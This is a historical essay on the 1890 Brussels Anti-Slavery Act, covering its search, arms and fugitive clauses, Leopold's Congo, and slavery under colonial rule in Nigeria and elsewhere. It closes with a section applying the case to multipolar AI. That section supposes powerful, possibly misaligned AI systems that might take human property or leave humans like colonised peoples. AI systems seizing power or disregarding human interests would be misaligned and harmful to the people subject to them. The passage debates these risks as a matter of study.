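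French diplomats had heard such proposals since 1818. On 20 December the French delegates declared that they had no authority to discuss a right of search, but they offered to discuss other ways of suppressing the trade. In January they proposed their own plan. Each navy would search only its own country's ships, except where an officer doubted that a ship had the right to its flag. A consul of the flag state would then investigate, and an international tribunal would settle any disagreement. An international office would keep a register of ships.

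On 6 February the British made two large concessions. They would use the search rights in their existing treaties only inside the zone, and only against ships of under 500 tons. In return they wanted strict rules on who could fly a European flag, as the French had suggested. They thought the tribunal was unnecessary.

The delegates left the drafting to Fyodor Martens, a Russian international lawyer whose government had no stake in the quarrel. He reported on 17 February that he saw no fundamental contradiction between the two plans. He wrote that the slave trade now survived only in East Africa, where it used local boats along a coast that European powers almost entirely controlled, so they could work against it on land and sea together. His draft went into the Act with few changes.

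The compromise worked because Britain gave up rights it no longer needed, now that the Atlantic slave trade had ended. Few dhows reached the 500-ton limit, but large European merchant ships did, so French and American owners had much less to fear from British officers. The inspections would fall almost entirely on boats from Arabia, Persia, India and East Africa. The maritime powers had argued for seventy years about who could stop whose ships, and they settled the matter largely to the disadvantage of shipowners whose only representatives in Brussels were Kirk and the delegates of the Ottoman sultan and the shah.

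In June 1891 the French Chamber of Deputies refused to authorise ratification because it objected to even these measures at sea. The Institute of International Law, a society of leading jurists, tried to reassure the deputies that the Act did not bring back a broad right of search. France ratified on 2 January 1892 but left out Articles XXI to XXIII, which defined the search zone and its limits, and Articles XLII to LXI, which covered stopping and trying suspected ships. The older Anglo-French instructions on checking a ship's flag stayed in force for French ships.

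Britain had wanted a general right of search. It got a smaller version of rights it already held by treaty, and the country that had resisted longest was still exempt from them. Allain is therefore generous in describing the Act as the universal agreement on the slave trade at sea that Britain had sought for 75 years.

### Import duties for the Congo

The other hard bargain was over customs revenue, without which Leopold argued he could not pay for a campaign against the slavers. In a separate declaration, also dated 2 July 1890, the powers let governments in the Congo basin charge import duties of up to 10 per cent of goods' value. According to Hansard, Sir James Fergusson, a Foreign Office minister, told the Commons in August that the conference had allowed this "chiefly in order to enable the State" to carry out the measures against the slave trade.

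Nobody had to spend the money on those measures. The declaration, partly printed in The Gazette, was to last fifteen years. If the powers reached no new agreement by then, they would return to the rules of the Berlin Act but keep the power to charge import duties of up to 10 per cent. So in practice, Leopold had permanently escaped the ban on import duties. In a later declaration (FCDO 1912), the powers let governments in the basin charge more than 10 per cent on weapons and ammunition.

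The Dutch, whose merchants did a large trade on the lower Congo, held out against the duties. Lavigerie treated the tariff dispute as a question of whether Africa would be saved, and he wrote to the Dutch royal family in September 1890. In *Cardinal Lavigerie's Letter to the King of Holland*, he begged the king, through the queen, to hasten the salvation of "an entire continent doomed to torment and death". The Netherlands gave way and deposited its ratification in July 1891 with most of the other signatories.

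### Stations, railways and companies

The Act has a hundred articles. In the preamble the signatories stated three aims: to end the crimes and devastation of the slave trade, to protect the "aboriginal population of Africa" effectively, and to bring the continent peace and civilisation. Vivian had wanted to start with the sea, but the delegates put the interior first. In Article I they declared that these were the most effective means against the slave trade there:

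1. administrative, judicial, religious and military services in African territories under the sovereignty or protectorate of "civilized nations"
2. strongly occupied stations in the interior
3. roads, and above all railways, to replace human porters
4. steamboats on rivers and lakes, with fortified posts on the banks
5. telegraph lines
6. expeditions and mobile columns of troops
7. limits on importing firearms, at least modern ones

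Apart from its references to slaves, this is a plan for colonising a continent, though it made some sense as a way to fight the slave trade. Raiders could come and go because nobody in their path could stop them, and caravans often used captives to carry ivory to the coast, so a railway might reduce the demand for them. But the delegates did not consider any method that left Africans in charge, and the list includes no help, such as money or weapons, for rulers who opposed the raids. The term "civilised nations", which in 1815 meant the governments that the powers wished to inform of their declaration, had come by 1890 to mean the governments that ought to rule Africa.

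Article II also required the stations to shelter Africans in danger, including people from independent communities, and to help those ruled by the power that ran the station to defend themselves. Officials would arbitrate in wars between peoples, teach farming and trades, and end "barbarous customs" such as human sacrifice. They would also help commercial enterprises, supervise labour contracts with Africans, prepare for plantations and trading settlements, protect missions of every creed and look after explorers. A post built to stop slave caravans could therefore also serve as a law court, a labour office and a base for a trading company.

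The Act bound governments to these measures only loosely. Under Article III each government would proceed gradually, "as circumstances may permit", in its own possessions and under its own direction. It could use the listed means or any others it thought suitable.

Article IV let a government hand some or all of these duties to chartered companies, private firms licensed by a government to administer territory, though it remained directly responsible for what they undertook. Such companies already ran, or claimed to run, much of East Africa and the lower Niger, and Britain had chartered another for southern Africa about three weeks before the conference opened. The clause was remarkable because in 1888 one company's attempt to govern had set off a war. Private associations, such as Lavigerie's volunteers, could also help, but only with a colonial government's permission, under official control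 and without sovereign powers.

### Guns and spirits

The signatories banned the import of firearms, and especially of modern rifles, between latitudes 20° north and 22° south, from the Atlantic to the Indian Ocean. The zone covered most of Africa south of the Sahara and the islands within 100 nautical miles of the coast. The signatories wrote that guns played a leading part in slave raids and in wars between African peoples, and that without restrictions the survival of the African population was "a radical impossibility".

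Importers had to deposit every gun in a public warehouse. Officials could release only flintlock muskets and common gunpowder for general sale, and never for sale in a region with an active slave trade. Anyone who took guns out to sell had to report every six months where the guns had gone. Rifles could go only to governments arming their own forces, travellers with a declaration from their government, and individuals who could satisfy the authorities that they would not pass the weapons on. Each permitted rifle carried an official mark, and its owner needed a five-year licence. A government on the coast had to let weapons through to another signatory's territory inland, unless it feared for its own safety.

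Fewer guns for slave raiders would have helped their victims. But the rules applied equally to a raider, a village defending itself against raiders and a kingdom resisting Europeans. All three could buy flintlocks at best, while colonial troops carried breech-loading rifles. The rules also did nothing about raiders who already had modern weapons. The signatories may well have believed what they wrote about the survival of Africans, but they had just seen in East Africa how useful an arms ban could be against a revolt.

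The rules on spirits covered the same zone. Where people did not yet drink distilled liquor, because of their religion or for other reasons, governments had to ban importing and making it, except in limited amounts for the "non-native population". Elsewhere they had to charge a duty of at least 15 francs per hectolitre for three years, and could then raise it to 25 francs. The initial minimum was low, at 15 centimes a litre, and the money went to the colonial treasury.

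### Dhows and their passengers

At sea, the zone ran from the coast of Baluchistan, in what is now Pakistan and Iran, to Quelimane in Mozambique, and included the Persian Gulf, the Red Sea and the waters around Madagascar. An officer who suspected a ship of under 500 tons could send a boat to look at its papers. He could search the hold only if the ship's flag state had agreed to searches by treaty. If he found evidence of slaving, he had to take the ship to the nearest port with an official of its flag state.

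That official held the inquiry in the presence of one of the captor's officers, and the flag state's own courts or consuls tried the case. This system replaced the two-judge bench of the mixed commissions and was closer to what France had always wanted. If the official found slaves aboard, they went free once the court gave its judgment, and the captor got the ship. If the seizure was wrongful, the owner had a right to compensation, and either side could take a dispute over the amount to arbitration. Under Article LV, "natives in the pay of the contracting Governments" could not serve as arbitrators.

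The stricter rules applied to "native vessels", meaning boats of local build or rig, or with a captain and most of the crew from the shores of the Indian Ocean, the Red Sea or the Gulf. Such a vessel could fly a signatory's flag only if its owner was a subject of that state or under its protection, owned property locally or gave security, and had no conviction for slaving. The licence to fly the flag lasted one year. France had accepted this part of the Act, and in 1905 an arbitration tribunal at The Hague held France to the rule on owners in a dispute over dhows from Muscat that flew the French flag.

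Officials also had to question every black sailor before he joined a dhow, to make sure he was going freely. They could give him "a distinctive mark" so that nobody could take his place. They questioned black passengers too and wrote down each one's name, sex and height. Black children could travel only with relatives or with people known to be respectable. Black passengers could board or land only where a signatory had an official. Small fishing and coasting boats were exempt.

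These questions might give someone whom a dealer was passing off as a sailor their only chance to speak to an official. They also meant that a free African trader or pilgrim could no longer travel by dhow without a European official, or one working for a signatory, deciding whether he was free, while white steamer passengers were not questioned.

### What a slave could claim

The Act's most impressive clauses are those on people who escaped. Under Article VII, any fugitive slave on the continent who claimed a signatory's protection "shall receive it" in its official camps, stations and boats. A slave who reached a signatory's warship became free immediately and for good. A slave held on a dhow could demand freedom from any officer with the right to inspect it. The general promise to suppress the trade applied only as far as circumstances permitted, but these articles had no such condition.

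Signatories also promised to pass laws within a year against slave raiders, dealers and people who castrated boys and men to sell them as eunuchs. Officials were to send captives freed from a caravan home if possible. If not, the authorities were to help them earn a living and, if they wished, settle where they were. Unlike the British Act of 1807, the Brussels Act did not provide for apprenticeship, although it made officials responsible for the later employment of abandoned children.

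Governments had to set up liberation offices in the ports of the zone and in other places that slaves reached or passed through. These offices issued letters of freedom and had to investigate when a slave complained of illegal detention. A freed slave could always return to the office for protection, and anyone who took away a freed person's letters counted in law as a slave dealer. Governments also promised to encourage refuges for women and schools for freed children.

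Africans could therefore invoke the anti-slavery rule themselves, which the captives before the mixed commissions could not do. But they could do so only against slavers and only before a colonial official or an officer of another signatory, and they had nowhere to take a complaint against the official.

Slavery itself remained legal. Chapter IV addressed signatories "whose institutions recognize the existence of domestic slavery" and bound them only to stop importing, exporting and trading in African slaves. Separate articles covered three Muslim rulers. The signatories praised the Ottoman sultan for a law against the trade that he had approved on 16 December 1889, a month after the conference opened. They also expected him to watch the Arabian coast. The shah promised to patrol his waters in the Gulf. The sultan of Zanzibar had to enforce the new penalties strictly and open a liberation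 office.

This chapter names no European government, although slavery was common in many of the African territories that Europeans claimed. In 1885 the powers had promised to work against slavery itself in the Congo basin. Their Act of 1890 is much longer but says less about slavery itself, perhaps because the powers hoped to govern through slave-owning chiefs and merchants, whose support they would have lost by ending slavery at once.

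### Reports but no penalties

The signatories created two offices to collect information. One, at Zanzibar, held copies of ships' licences, reports of searches and court judgments from the maritime zone. Any signatory could send a delegate to this office, and those that did shared its costs. Naval officers could consult its files. The other, in the Belgian foreign ministry, gathered laws and statistics on slaves, weapons and spirits and published them for all the signatories.

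These reports were the only check on a government that broke its word. The signatories set no penalty, gave nobody the power to inspect a colony and named no court to hear complaints. The Brussels office could publish only what governments sent it, and governments had promised to send information as fully and as quickly "as they shall consider possible". The signatories could revise the Act only by common consent, so a government at fault could block any tightening of the rules. They made each government directly responsible for its chartered companies but did not say to whom it was responsible.

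The Act gave a shipowner a remedy that it did not give an African whose village a column of troops had burned by mistake. If a warship stopped the shipowner's dhow without good reason, he could claim damages, and the captor's government had to pay within six months of his acquittal. The powers knew how to write enforceable remedies, having included them in treaties since 1817. They provided one for wrongful searches because those could harm one another's subjects.

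### Protection and power in the same clauses

The clauses can be sorted by what Africans and colonial governments each stood to gain from them:

| Clause | What Africans could gain | What colonial governments could gain | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum for fugitive slaves | Shelter or freedom on request | Little | Protection |
| Liberation offices and letters | Proof of freedom, and help if someone ignored it | Little | Protection |
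| Laws against raiders and dealers | Punishment of their captors | Little beyond wider criminal law | Protection |
| Chartered companies | Nothing directly | Administration at private expense | Power |
| Aid to commerce and plantations | Perhaps supervised contracts | Trade and labour | Power |
| Import duties in the Congo basin | Nothing directly | Revenue with no conditions | Power |
| Stations, railways and columns | A refuge nearby and less forced porterage | A military hold on the interior | Both |
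| Arms ban | Fewer guns for raiders | Near-monopoly of modern rifles | Both |
| Rules on spirits | Less cheap liquor | Customs revenue | Both |
| Checks on dhow passengers | A chance to report a kidnapping | Control over travel by sea | Both |

The first group depended heavily on the stations. A woman who escaped from a caravan near Lake Tanganyika could claim asylum only if there was a station she could reach. A defender of the Act could fairly say that the powers could not have protected people in such places without occupying them. But a government could build the stations, arm its troops and collect the duties without freeing anyone.

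*In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), a history of humanitarian intervention, describes the fight against the slave trade as giving Europeans an effective "carte blanche" to intervene in African realms in the name of civilisation. This slightly overstates the legal effect of the Brussels Act. The signatories awarded one another no territory and promised to act only in their "respective possessions". They also accepted duties towards fugitives that a government with a free hand would not have needed to take on.

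The limit to possessions had little practical effect in 1890, because the powers did not yet control most of the territory they claimed. In the agreement of 1 July, the day before Kirk and Goehring signed the Act, Britain and Germany had divided East Africa between them from the coast to the border of the Congo state. Neither had soldiers or officials in more than a small part of it. Under Article I, sending soldiers and officials there was now the most effective action they could take against the slave trade.

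## After 1890: conquest, the Congo and slavery under colonial rule

The Brussels Act came into force on 31 August 1891. Over the next two decades, the colonial powers did much of what Article I had recommended against the slave trade. They occupied the interior, built railways, put steamers on the rivers and sent out columns of troops. They also stopped most large-scale slave raiding. But the Congo Free State used its posts and steamers to force people to collect rubber, and governments elsewhere were slow to free the slaves under their rule.

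### War in the eastern Congo

Until about 1890 the Free State was little more than a loose network of armed trading posts along the Congo and its tributaries. *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo* (Roes 2010) describes it as one of several expanding powers in a region already at war, as slave and ivory traders pushed in from Zanzibar, the Nile and Angola. The best-known of these traders in the east was Tippu Tip, a Zanzibari who dealt in ivory and slaves. Leopold could not remove him, and in 1887 agreed to make him governor of the Stanley Falls district. Tippu Tip was still governor in 1889, when Leopold hosted the Brussels conference on slave raiding.

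Tippu Tip soon retired to Zanzibar, and his son Sefu took his place. In the spring of 1892 Sefu's men attacked Free State personnel, including ivory traders, and the fighting lasted until the end of 1894. The Free State had about 3,500 regular soldiers and several times as many African allies. The most important ally was Ngongo Lutete, a Tetela leader whom slavers had captured as a boy. He had joined Tippu Tip in 1886 and changed sides in mid-1892. A year later Free State officers executed him for treachery, and his execution led the garrison at Luluabourg to mutiny in 1895.

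Private campaigners also joined in. The Belgian society that Cardinal Lavigerie's preaching inspired paid for four military expeditions in the 1890s. Captain Alphonse Jacques, who led one of them, founded the fort of Albertville on Lake Tanganyika in January 1892.

The Free State's victory broke the Zanzibari traders' power in the eastern Congo, which was the sort of result the signatories had promised. It is less clear how much the people there gained. Roes describes the Free State's columns as "plunder machines as well as conquering armies". They carried few supplies, so they raided for food, slaves and booty wherever they went. For several years the army also got many of its recruits by "liberating" slaves, which in practice meant enlisting prisoners of war. British officials in Freetown had similarly enlisted captives from slave ships, though they had not captured them in their own wars.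 The Mbole, whom the Free State claimed to have rescued from slave raiders, called its officials Atama-Atama, the name they had already given the raiders.

### Rubber

The Free State was still losing money. At the Brussels conference Leopold had won the right to charge import duties, but he also had expensive plans, including expeditions to the Nile, and wanted the Congo to pay for them. European demand for rubber, which grew wild in the Congo's forests, was rising quickly. In 1891 his government declared that all vacant land belonged to the state, which gave it most of the rubber forests. It leased large areas to companies such as Abir and Anversoise and kept a large financial stake in the companies. It also treated forced labour as a tax. Officials reasoned that since Africans had no coins, they could pay for their own administration and "civilisation" in rubber.

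The historian Robert Harms, whom Roes quotes, describes how Abir collected rubber. The company's agent listed every man in a village and set each a quota of four kilos of dry rubber a fortnight. He stationed armed sentries in the village, often former slaves, who lived well at the villagers' expense. The sentries flogged, imprisoned or shot men who fell short of their quotas. Each company post had about eighty men with modern rifles. If a revolt grew too large for them, steamers could bring troops from the state's base at Basankusu within a few days.

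Agents also took hostages. Punitive expeditions killed people and burned crops in villages that repeatedly missed their quotas. The system began in the Equator district in 1893 and spread to other rubber regions. By about 1900 the state's deficits had turned into large surpluses.

The Brussels delegates had recommended posts, steamboats and mobile columns for use against slave raiders, but these were just as effective against anyone else. Leopold could truthfully report that he had set them up, and nobody had the power to inspect how he used them.

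In November 1903 the Free State limited forced labour to 40 hours a month for each adult. But officials converted the hours into amounts of produce using a complicated scale, which made it easy to demand more. The administration in Brussels also told them that the new rules should regularise existing practice and that revenue should keep rising.

### Casement, Morel and annexation

European merchants protested first, because Leopold's claim to the forests had shut them out of the rubber trade. Missionaries, travellers and former officials then described the killings. In 1903 the British consul, Roger Casement, travelled up the river to investigate, and the British government published his report early in 1904. In March that year Casement, the journalist E. D. Morel and Henry Grattan Guinness, a missionary doctor, founded the Congo Reform Association.

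Lumen Learning's *Administration of the Belgian Congo* records that Casement's report led to the punishment of several white officials for killings during a rubber expedition. One of them, a Belgian, was responsible for the shooting of at least 122 people. Leopold sent out a commission of inquiry, and its report, published on 30 October 1905, made the Congo a political issue in Belgium too. On 15 November 1908 Belgium annexed the Free State and put it under the control of the Belgian parliament. Roes thinks continued foreign pressure contributed a good deal to the annexation.

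Between 1908 and 1910 Belgium began to replace the labour tax with taxes in coin. King Albert I declared in 1910 that Belgians no longer colonised "by importing weapons and alcohol". Morel judged that Belgium's annexation of the Congo had brought "no change whatsoever". *After Red Rubber*, by Van Oost and Henriet, reviews this dispute and reaches a view much closer to Morel's. Its evidence is a company's violence, a ruthless military operation and a civil servant's sexual abuses in the Aruwimi district between 1908 and 1914. In some areas the rubber system had collapsed before the annexation, because the wild rubber had run out, many of the people had died and others had fought back. But in the Kasai and Lomami regions, forced collection continued after 1908.

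### How many people died?

Estimates of the fall in the Congo's population under Leopold range from 1.2 million to 10 million, according to *Atrocities in the Congo Free State*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. The range is wide because nobody had counted the population in 1885 and nobody recorded most of the deaths.

The highest estimates of the death toll rest on the view that about half the population perished, which Adam Hochschild's *King Leopold's Ghost* made widely known. Calculating a death toll from that share requires knowing the original population. Sceptics such as the Belgian historian Jean Stengers object that some of the highest numbers go back to fanciful calculations by the explorer Henry Morton Stanley. They also point out that sleeping sickness and smallpox killed a great many people.

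Roes accepts that no firm total is possible but thinks this is a poor reason to drop the subject. Local evidence of massacres, famine and empty districts is plentiful, and later surveys found fewer people than expected in certain age groups. The epidemics were also connected to Leopold's rule, since they spread along the state's new transport routes among people whom forced labour had left hungry and exhausted. Because families had fewer children and some people fled, the fall in population is not a count of deaths, let alone of killings. A loss of several million seems quite possible, though any exact number is a guess.

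### What the arms rules did

The Brussels rules generally allowed Africans nothing better than flintlock muskets. They grew partly out of the blockade of East Africa in 1888–89. Brahm (2021), in *Banning the sale of modern firearms in Africa*, argues that they served the joint interests of the imperial powers during the scramble for territory. The exceptions fit this argument. A government could send modern weapons across another's colony for forces protecting "missionary or commercial stations", according to the text in Qatar Digital Library's *File 5/6 I Brussels Conference and general rules and procedure*. This exception covered a rubber company's post but not the village that had to supply the rubber.

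The arms ban was hard to enforce. Smugglers in East Africa and the Gulf changed their routes, flags and suppliers. Colonial governments tried secret agents, searches of dhows and punitive expeditions, with limited success. Many Africans had good reason to keep buying guns, which they needed for hunting and self-defence. The ban probably worked best where colonial officials already governed, so it would have disarmed people under colonial rule more thoroughly than raiders beyond it.

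Samori Ture, who built a large state in the West African savanna, was both a slave raider and one of the most determined opponents of French conquest. He sold captives on a massive scale to pay for horses and guns. An effective ban would have spared many of his victims and also helped the French army. But he kept taking captives until the French defeated him in 1898.

Ethiopia did better. Its army had tens of thousands of modern rifles, some from Italy, when it destroyed an Italian force at Adwa in 1896. A ruler could still arm himself if he had access to the coast and could play several European governments off against one another.

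The Brussels arms rules can explain only a small part of Britain's defeat of Sokoto, a large Muslim state in what is now northern Nigeria. Plaut (2025), in *Britain and the Sokoto Caliphate conflict and slavery*, puts the British force in 1903 at 21 officers and 500 soldiers with machine guns and artillery. This force beat 2,000 cavalry and 6,000 infantry. Even without a ban, Sokoto could hardly have bought enough artillery to match it. The rules made it harder for African rulers to catch up, but Europeans were already far better armed when the rules were signed.

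### Slaves in Northern Nigeria

When Britain conquered Sokoto, about a quarter of its people were slaves. Lovejoy (1990), in *Concubinage in the Sokoto caliphate*, estimates that there were some 2.5 million slaves in a population of ten million, and thinks this is conservative. Among modern slave societies, only the United States may have had more slaves.

British policy on slavery in Northern Nigeria was chiefly the work of Frederick Lugard, who became high commissioner there in 1900. He abolished the legal status of slavery. In principle, this meant that courts would no longer enforce a master's claim to a slave, but the government neither freed slaves nor banned owning them. *The debate on legal-status abolition* (Lovejoy and Hogendorn, 1993) traces the method back to British India. Lugard was especially influenced by Sir John Kirk, who had signed the Brussels Act for the sultan of Zanzibar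 and was responsible for applying the same policy there in 1897. Lugard's government also banned slave raiding and trading, and declared that all children born after 1 April 1901 were free.

In law, a slave could therefore leave, and a great many did, more than officials had expected. In *Fugitive slaves and the crisis in slavery policy*, another chapter of their book, Lovejoy and Hogendorn find that officials discouraged runaways and sometimes obstructed them. Officials were supposed to protect only runaways who showed signs of severe ill-treatment.

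*Concubinage and the Status of Women Slaves in Early Colonial Northern Nigeria* (Lovejoy, 1988) shows from court and government records that women had the hardest time. Many were concubines, slaves whom their masters kept for sex and whom Islamic law freed at the master's death if they had borne him a child. Lugard thought their case was "a question of marriage rather than slavery" and pointed out that a wife could be made to return in England too. A woman who ran away normally had to get her freedom through a court, which meant somebody had to pay her master. In Nupe the price was £5 to £10. If no man came forward, the British official there handed the woman to the emir's elderly mother until a husband who could pay turned up, usually within a month.

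In 1902 so many women fled to the British fort at Bauchi that Temple, the official in charge, put up a notice in the market warning that slaves who ran to the fort would be punished and sent back. This broke the promise to protect fugitives that Britain had made at Brussels in 1890, but runaways in Bauchi had no way to complain.

A woman who absolutely refused to go back was supposed to be safe. But Agunge, aged thirty, was held in irons in the Ilorin jail for refusing to marry a disabled man. The authorities released her in December 1906. Registers of freed slaves from 1905 and 1906 list 627 people, 403 of them female. Lovejoy warns that the registers omit far more people, who ran away or made private arrangements with their masters.

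Slaves who wanted to buy their freedom had to earn enough to pay a tax to the new government, a fee to the master for permission to work independently, and the ransom itself, according to Lovejoy and Hogendorn's *The colonial economy and the slaves* (1993). There was little paid work before the railway reached Kano in 1912. According to a review in the journal *Choice*, quoted by Powell's, the book's appendix covers 102,000 slaves who bought their freedom, which would be about 4 per cent of Lovejoy's estimate.

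Lugard had practical reasons for going slowly. He governed through the emirs and was willing to keep them in office if they accepted British authority and gave up the slave trade, as Country Studies' *Frederick Lugard* explains. The emirs and their officials were also the largest slave owners. *Northern Nigeria*, an official memorandum on taxation, reports that chiefs and landowners were short of labour because the supply of new slaves had stopped and many slaves had "asserted their freedom". According to the memorandum, a regular tax on the peasants would give the chiefs an income without raiding, and the need to find coins for it would be a "powerful stimulant to labour and industry".

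Many officials predicted that slavery would die a "natural death", according to *Legal-status abolition*, the last chapter of Lovejoy and Hogendorn's book. Slavery was slow to end. Britain did not outlaw slave-holding in Northern Nigeria until 1936, and it never declared concubinage illegal.

### Less raiding, more forced labour

Other colonies followed much the same pattern. British commanders proclaimed emancipation in the kingdom of Benin in 1897, which helped undermine its ruler. In 1901 the government of Southern Nigeria forbade servants to leave their masters. French officers rewarded their African soldiers with captives during the conquest, because captives were the most valuable booty. In 1927 the law in Sierra Leone still let masters outside the old colony use "reasonable force" to recapture runaways.

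Slaves often left their masters before governments acted to free them. In 1905 people began leaving their masters around Banamba, in what is now Mali, and the movement spread. Chiefs threatened to stop paying taxes unless the French sent the runaways back. The French forcibly returned one group of 200 and then gave up. The historian Martin Klein estimates that over 30 per cent of the people in French West Africa were slaves at the start of the century, and that probably more than a million left between 1905 and 1913. The French had also abolished the legal status of slavery by then, so they could cite that law afterwards.

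Slave-holding within West Africa had grown during the nineteenth century as the Atlantic trade declined. By 1912 the colonial powers had ended regular slave raiding and trading in most of the region, and the remaining cases were mostly secret kidnappings of children. Slaves who left were much less likely to be captured again on the road, and slavery could not last indefinitely once courts stopped backing masters. But ending raids was also in a colonial government's interest, because raiders emptied villages that could otherwise grow crops and pay taxes. Ending slavery itself, however, threatened the government's income and its alliance with the chiefs.

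Governments also found new ways to make people work. Until 1946, the French requisitioned workers for roads and railways, and for white planters in Côte d'Ivoire. The British generally ordered chiefs to supply men for road building and called it communal labour. This was not slavery, because it was usually for a limited period and nobody could inherit the obligation or sell the worker, but it could still force villagers to leave their own fields at harvest time.

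### Did opposition to slavery cause the conquest?

It is easy to argue from this record that opposing slavery was a pretext for conquest. *Zoning Control* (2022) argues that the powers carved up Africa politically at Berlin and supplied the legal justification at Brussels, by creating zones in which they gave themselves the power, and sometimes the duty, to act "in the guise of humanitarian ideals". Lovejoy and Hogendorn similarly conclude that Britain undertook the conquest of Sokoto as a campaign against slavery, although neither the company that began it nor the government that finished it wanted slavery to end. This record does not prove pretext, however, because people can break a promise they meant when they made it. Lugard had a few hundred soldiers and millions of slaves to deal with, and he may have believed that freeing them all at once would bring hunger and disorder.

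Older writers were more trusting of the powers' motives. *The Founding of the Congo Independent State* argues that the promoters of the Berlin conference, Leopold included, were "largely actuated by motives of humanity". Its evidence includes the November 1884 instructions from Lord Granville, the British foreign secretary, telling his delegate not to neglect the welfare of the natives. The Foreign Office files that Swanepoel (2025) cites in *Britain and the Association Internationale du Congo, January 1884* make Granville look less earnest. In February 1885 Granville learned that Leopold's agents had flogged Hausa workers from the Gold Coast, who were British subjects, for running away. The ringleader died after 600 lashes. Two months later Granville let Leopold hire men from Sierra Leone to replace them.

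Leopold's case is weak evidence that opposition to the slave trade was sincere. Swanepoel, following the historian Vincent Viaene, thinks Leopold wanted an income from a tropical colony. Roes, who also draws on Viaene, thinks Leopold's aims were more political than personal and not very different from those of keen imperialists in Britain, Germany or France. Neither puts the slave trade at the centre of his aims.

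The partition of Africa was well under way five years before the Brussels conference met, which counts against the idea that opposition to the slave trade caused it. France ratified a claim to the right bank of the Congo in November 1882, and Britain tried to block it in February 1884 by recognising Portugal's claim to the river mouth. Craven lists Germany's complaints against Britain that year, which were about Cameroon, Angra Pequeña in south-west Africa, Fiji and New Guinea. None of these quarrels was about slave raiding. Craven also quotes Thomas Pakenham: "The Scramble had precipitated Berlin." Swanepoel notes that the powers had settled many African boundaries before the Berlin conference opened.

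Rivalry explains much of why governments went on to occupy what they had claimed on paper. The historian John MacKenzie, whom Swanepoel cites, sees the scramble as a reaction to what Europeans feared might happen. Lugard first went to the Sokoto region in 1894 to reach Borgu before the French. But opposition to slavery made occupation easier to pay for. It helped Bismarck fund his war in East Africa through a parliament that might have refused the money, and it got Leopold his import duties. A few campaigners, such as the Belgians who paid for Jacques's expedition, seem to have wanted to fight slavers whether or not they gained territory.

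The best test of how much governments cared about the principle is what they did when it conflicted with their interests. Britain had paid for its naval patrols for half a century, under pressure from voters who followed the subject closely. In Africa after 1890, officials acted against slave raiding, which they also had an interest in stopping, but put off acting against slavery itself, where abolition conflicted with their interests. Most British voters probably thought that the empire had already abolished slavery, and officials rarely corrected them. Policy could change quickly when the public found out. The Sierra Leone ruling of 1927 caused an uproar in Britain and at the International Labour Office, and Britain abolished the legal status of slavery in the territory the next year.

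A mix of motives seems the most convincing explanation, though they did not matter equally. Governments often gave opposition to slavery as their reason for taking a territory, but it was seldom why they wanted it. Many of the people who repeated this reason were sincere. Their sincerity helped win public support for conquest, but they had little control over what officials did afterwards.

### Turning the principle on Leopold

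The Congo campaign is the best example of the principle being used against a colonial ruler. Leopold had presented himself as a philanthropist for thirty years, and the Berlin Act bound him to free trade and the protection of Africans. Morel and Casement could therefore accuse him of breaking his word, and other governments could take up the matter without seeming to question colonial rule in general.

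This also limited what the campaign could achieve. Roes points out that the reformers concentrated on monopolies, forced labour and the profits that went to Europe, because these violated the emerging standards for colonial government. They said less about the kinds of violence common in other colonies. French companies ran a similar concession system across the river. The reformers' remedy for Leopold was government by Belgium, and nobody asked the Congolese whether they wanted it. Europeans could use the principle to criticise Leopold as a bad colonial ruler, but not to question whether the Congo should have a colonial ruler at all.

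### From Saint-Germain to Ethiopia

The victors of the First World War replaced the Berlin and Brussels Acts with new conventions, signed at Saint-Germain-en-Laye on 10 September 1919. They promised to work for the complete suppression of slavery in all its forms, which was more than they had promised in 1890. But they dropped the detailed duties towards fugitives and freed slaves that had been the best part of the Brussels Act. They kept special zones for arms control and extended them from Africa to parts of the Middle East.

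In the Slavery Convention of 1926, members of the League of Nations agreed for the first time to define slavery as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises powers of ownership. They promised to abolish it "progressively and as soon as possible", which allowed a government to move as slowly as Lugard had. They also agreed to keep forced labour from turning into something like slavery, but still allowed it for public purposes. A separate convention on forced labour followed in 1930, which the colonial powers signed reluctantly.

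Slavery was still widespread in Ethiopia, one of the few African countries that Europeans had not conquered. When it joined the League of Nations in 1923, the other members made it accept the Saint-Germain obligations on slavery and on arms imports. Its government passed laws against the slave trade and began to free slaves, but enforced the laws weakly outside the capital. In September 1935 Mussolini's government gave the League a long memorandum on Ethiopian slavery and argued that such a country was unfit to be a member. Italian troops invaded on 3 October. Within two weeks their commander, General Emilio De Bono, had proclaimed the end of slavery in Tigray province.

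Italy's argument was much the same as the one European governments had accepted from each other in 1890, and slavery did exist in Ethiopia, as it had in the lands they took then. This time most of them rejected the argument, because Ethiopia was a member of the League of Nations and Italy had signed a promise to respect its territory. The League found that Italy had gone to war illegally and imposed economic sanctions, but left out oil. Italy annexed Ethiopia in May 1936.

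## What the case suggests about rules among AI systems concerning humans

Some writers on AI expect a future, usually called multipolar AI, in which several powerful AI systems, or groups of them, check one another so that none dominates. The systems would need some way to settle disputes without fighting, as the European powers did after 1815. Writers disagree about whether humans, who would be weaker than any of the systems, could rely on the same rules. The hopeful ones compare humans to foreigners living under another country's laws, while their critics compare them to the peoples Europeans colonised.

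### Living under someone else's law

In his 2009 blog post *Prefer Law To Values*, the economist Robin Hanson asks readers to imagine having to choose a new country to live in. They would want to prosper there without fearing for their lives or property. They would hardly look for weak or stupid inhabitants, or worry much about the inhabitants' values. Hanson thinks people should choose their future robots, including AI systems, by the same standard. Humans and robots can trade while robots are not vastly more capable. Once they are, humans will be more like people who retire abroad, with few skills to offer, and will mainly need the locals to respect what they own.

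Hanson writes that in the long run it matters most "that we all share a mutually acceptable law to keep the peace among us". In his view, robots need to use the same law with humans as they use among themselves, whether or not they are kind.

The blogger Guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, gives a reason why AI systems might respect human property even after human labour has become worthless. Secure property is a focal point, an arrangement that everyone keeps to because they expect others to. If AI systems took everything humans owned, each would have to wonder whether its own property was safe. On this view, humans could keep their property without being strong, useful or liked.

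The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AI system has a one in ten chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one system defeats all the others, there is a one in ten chance that it is aligned. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. Humans might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do, though they could die in wars between AI systems.

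This works only if the systems' chances of being aligned are independent. If each system has a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of twenty independent systems is aligned is 88 per cent. If all twenty are copies of one model, it is still 10 per cent.

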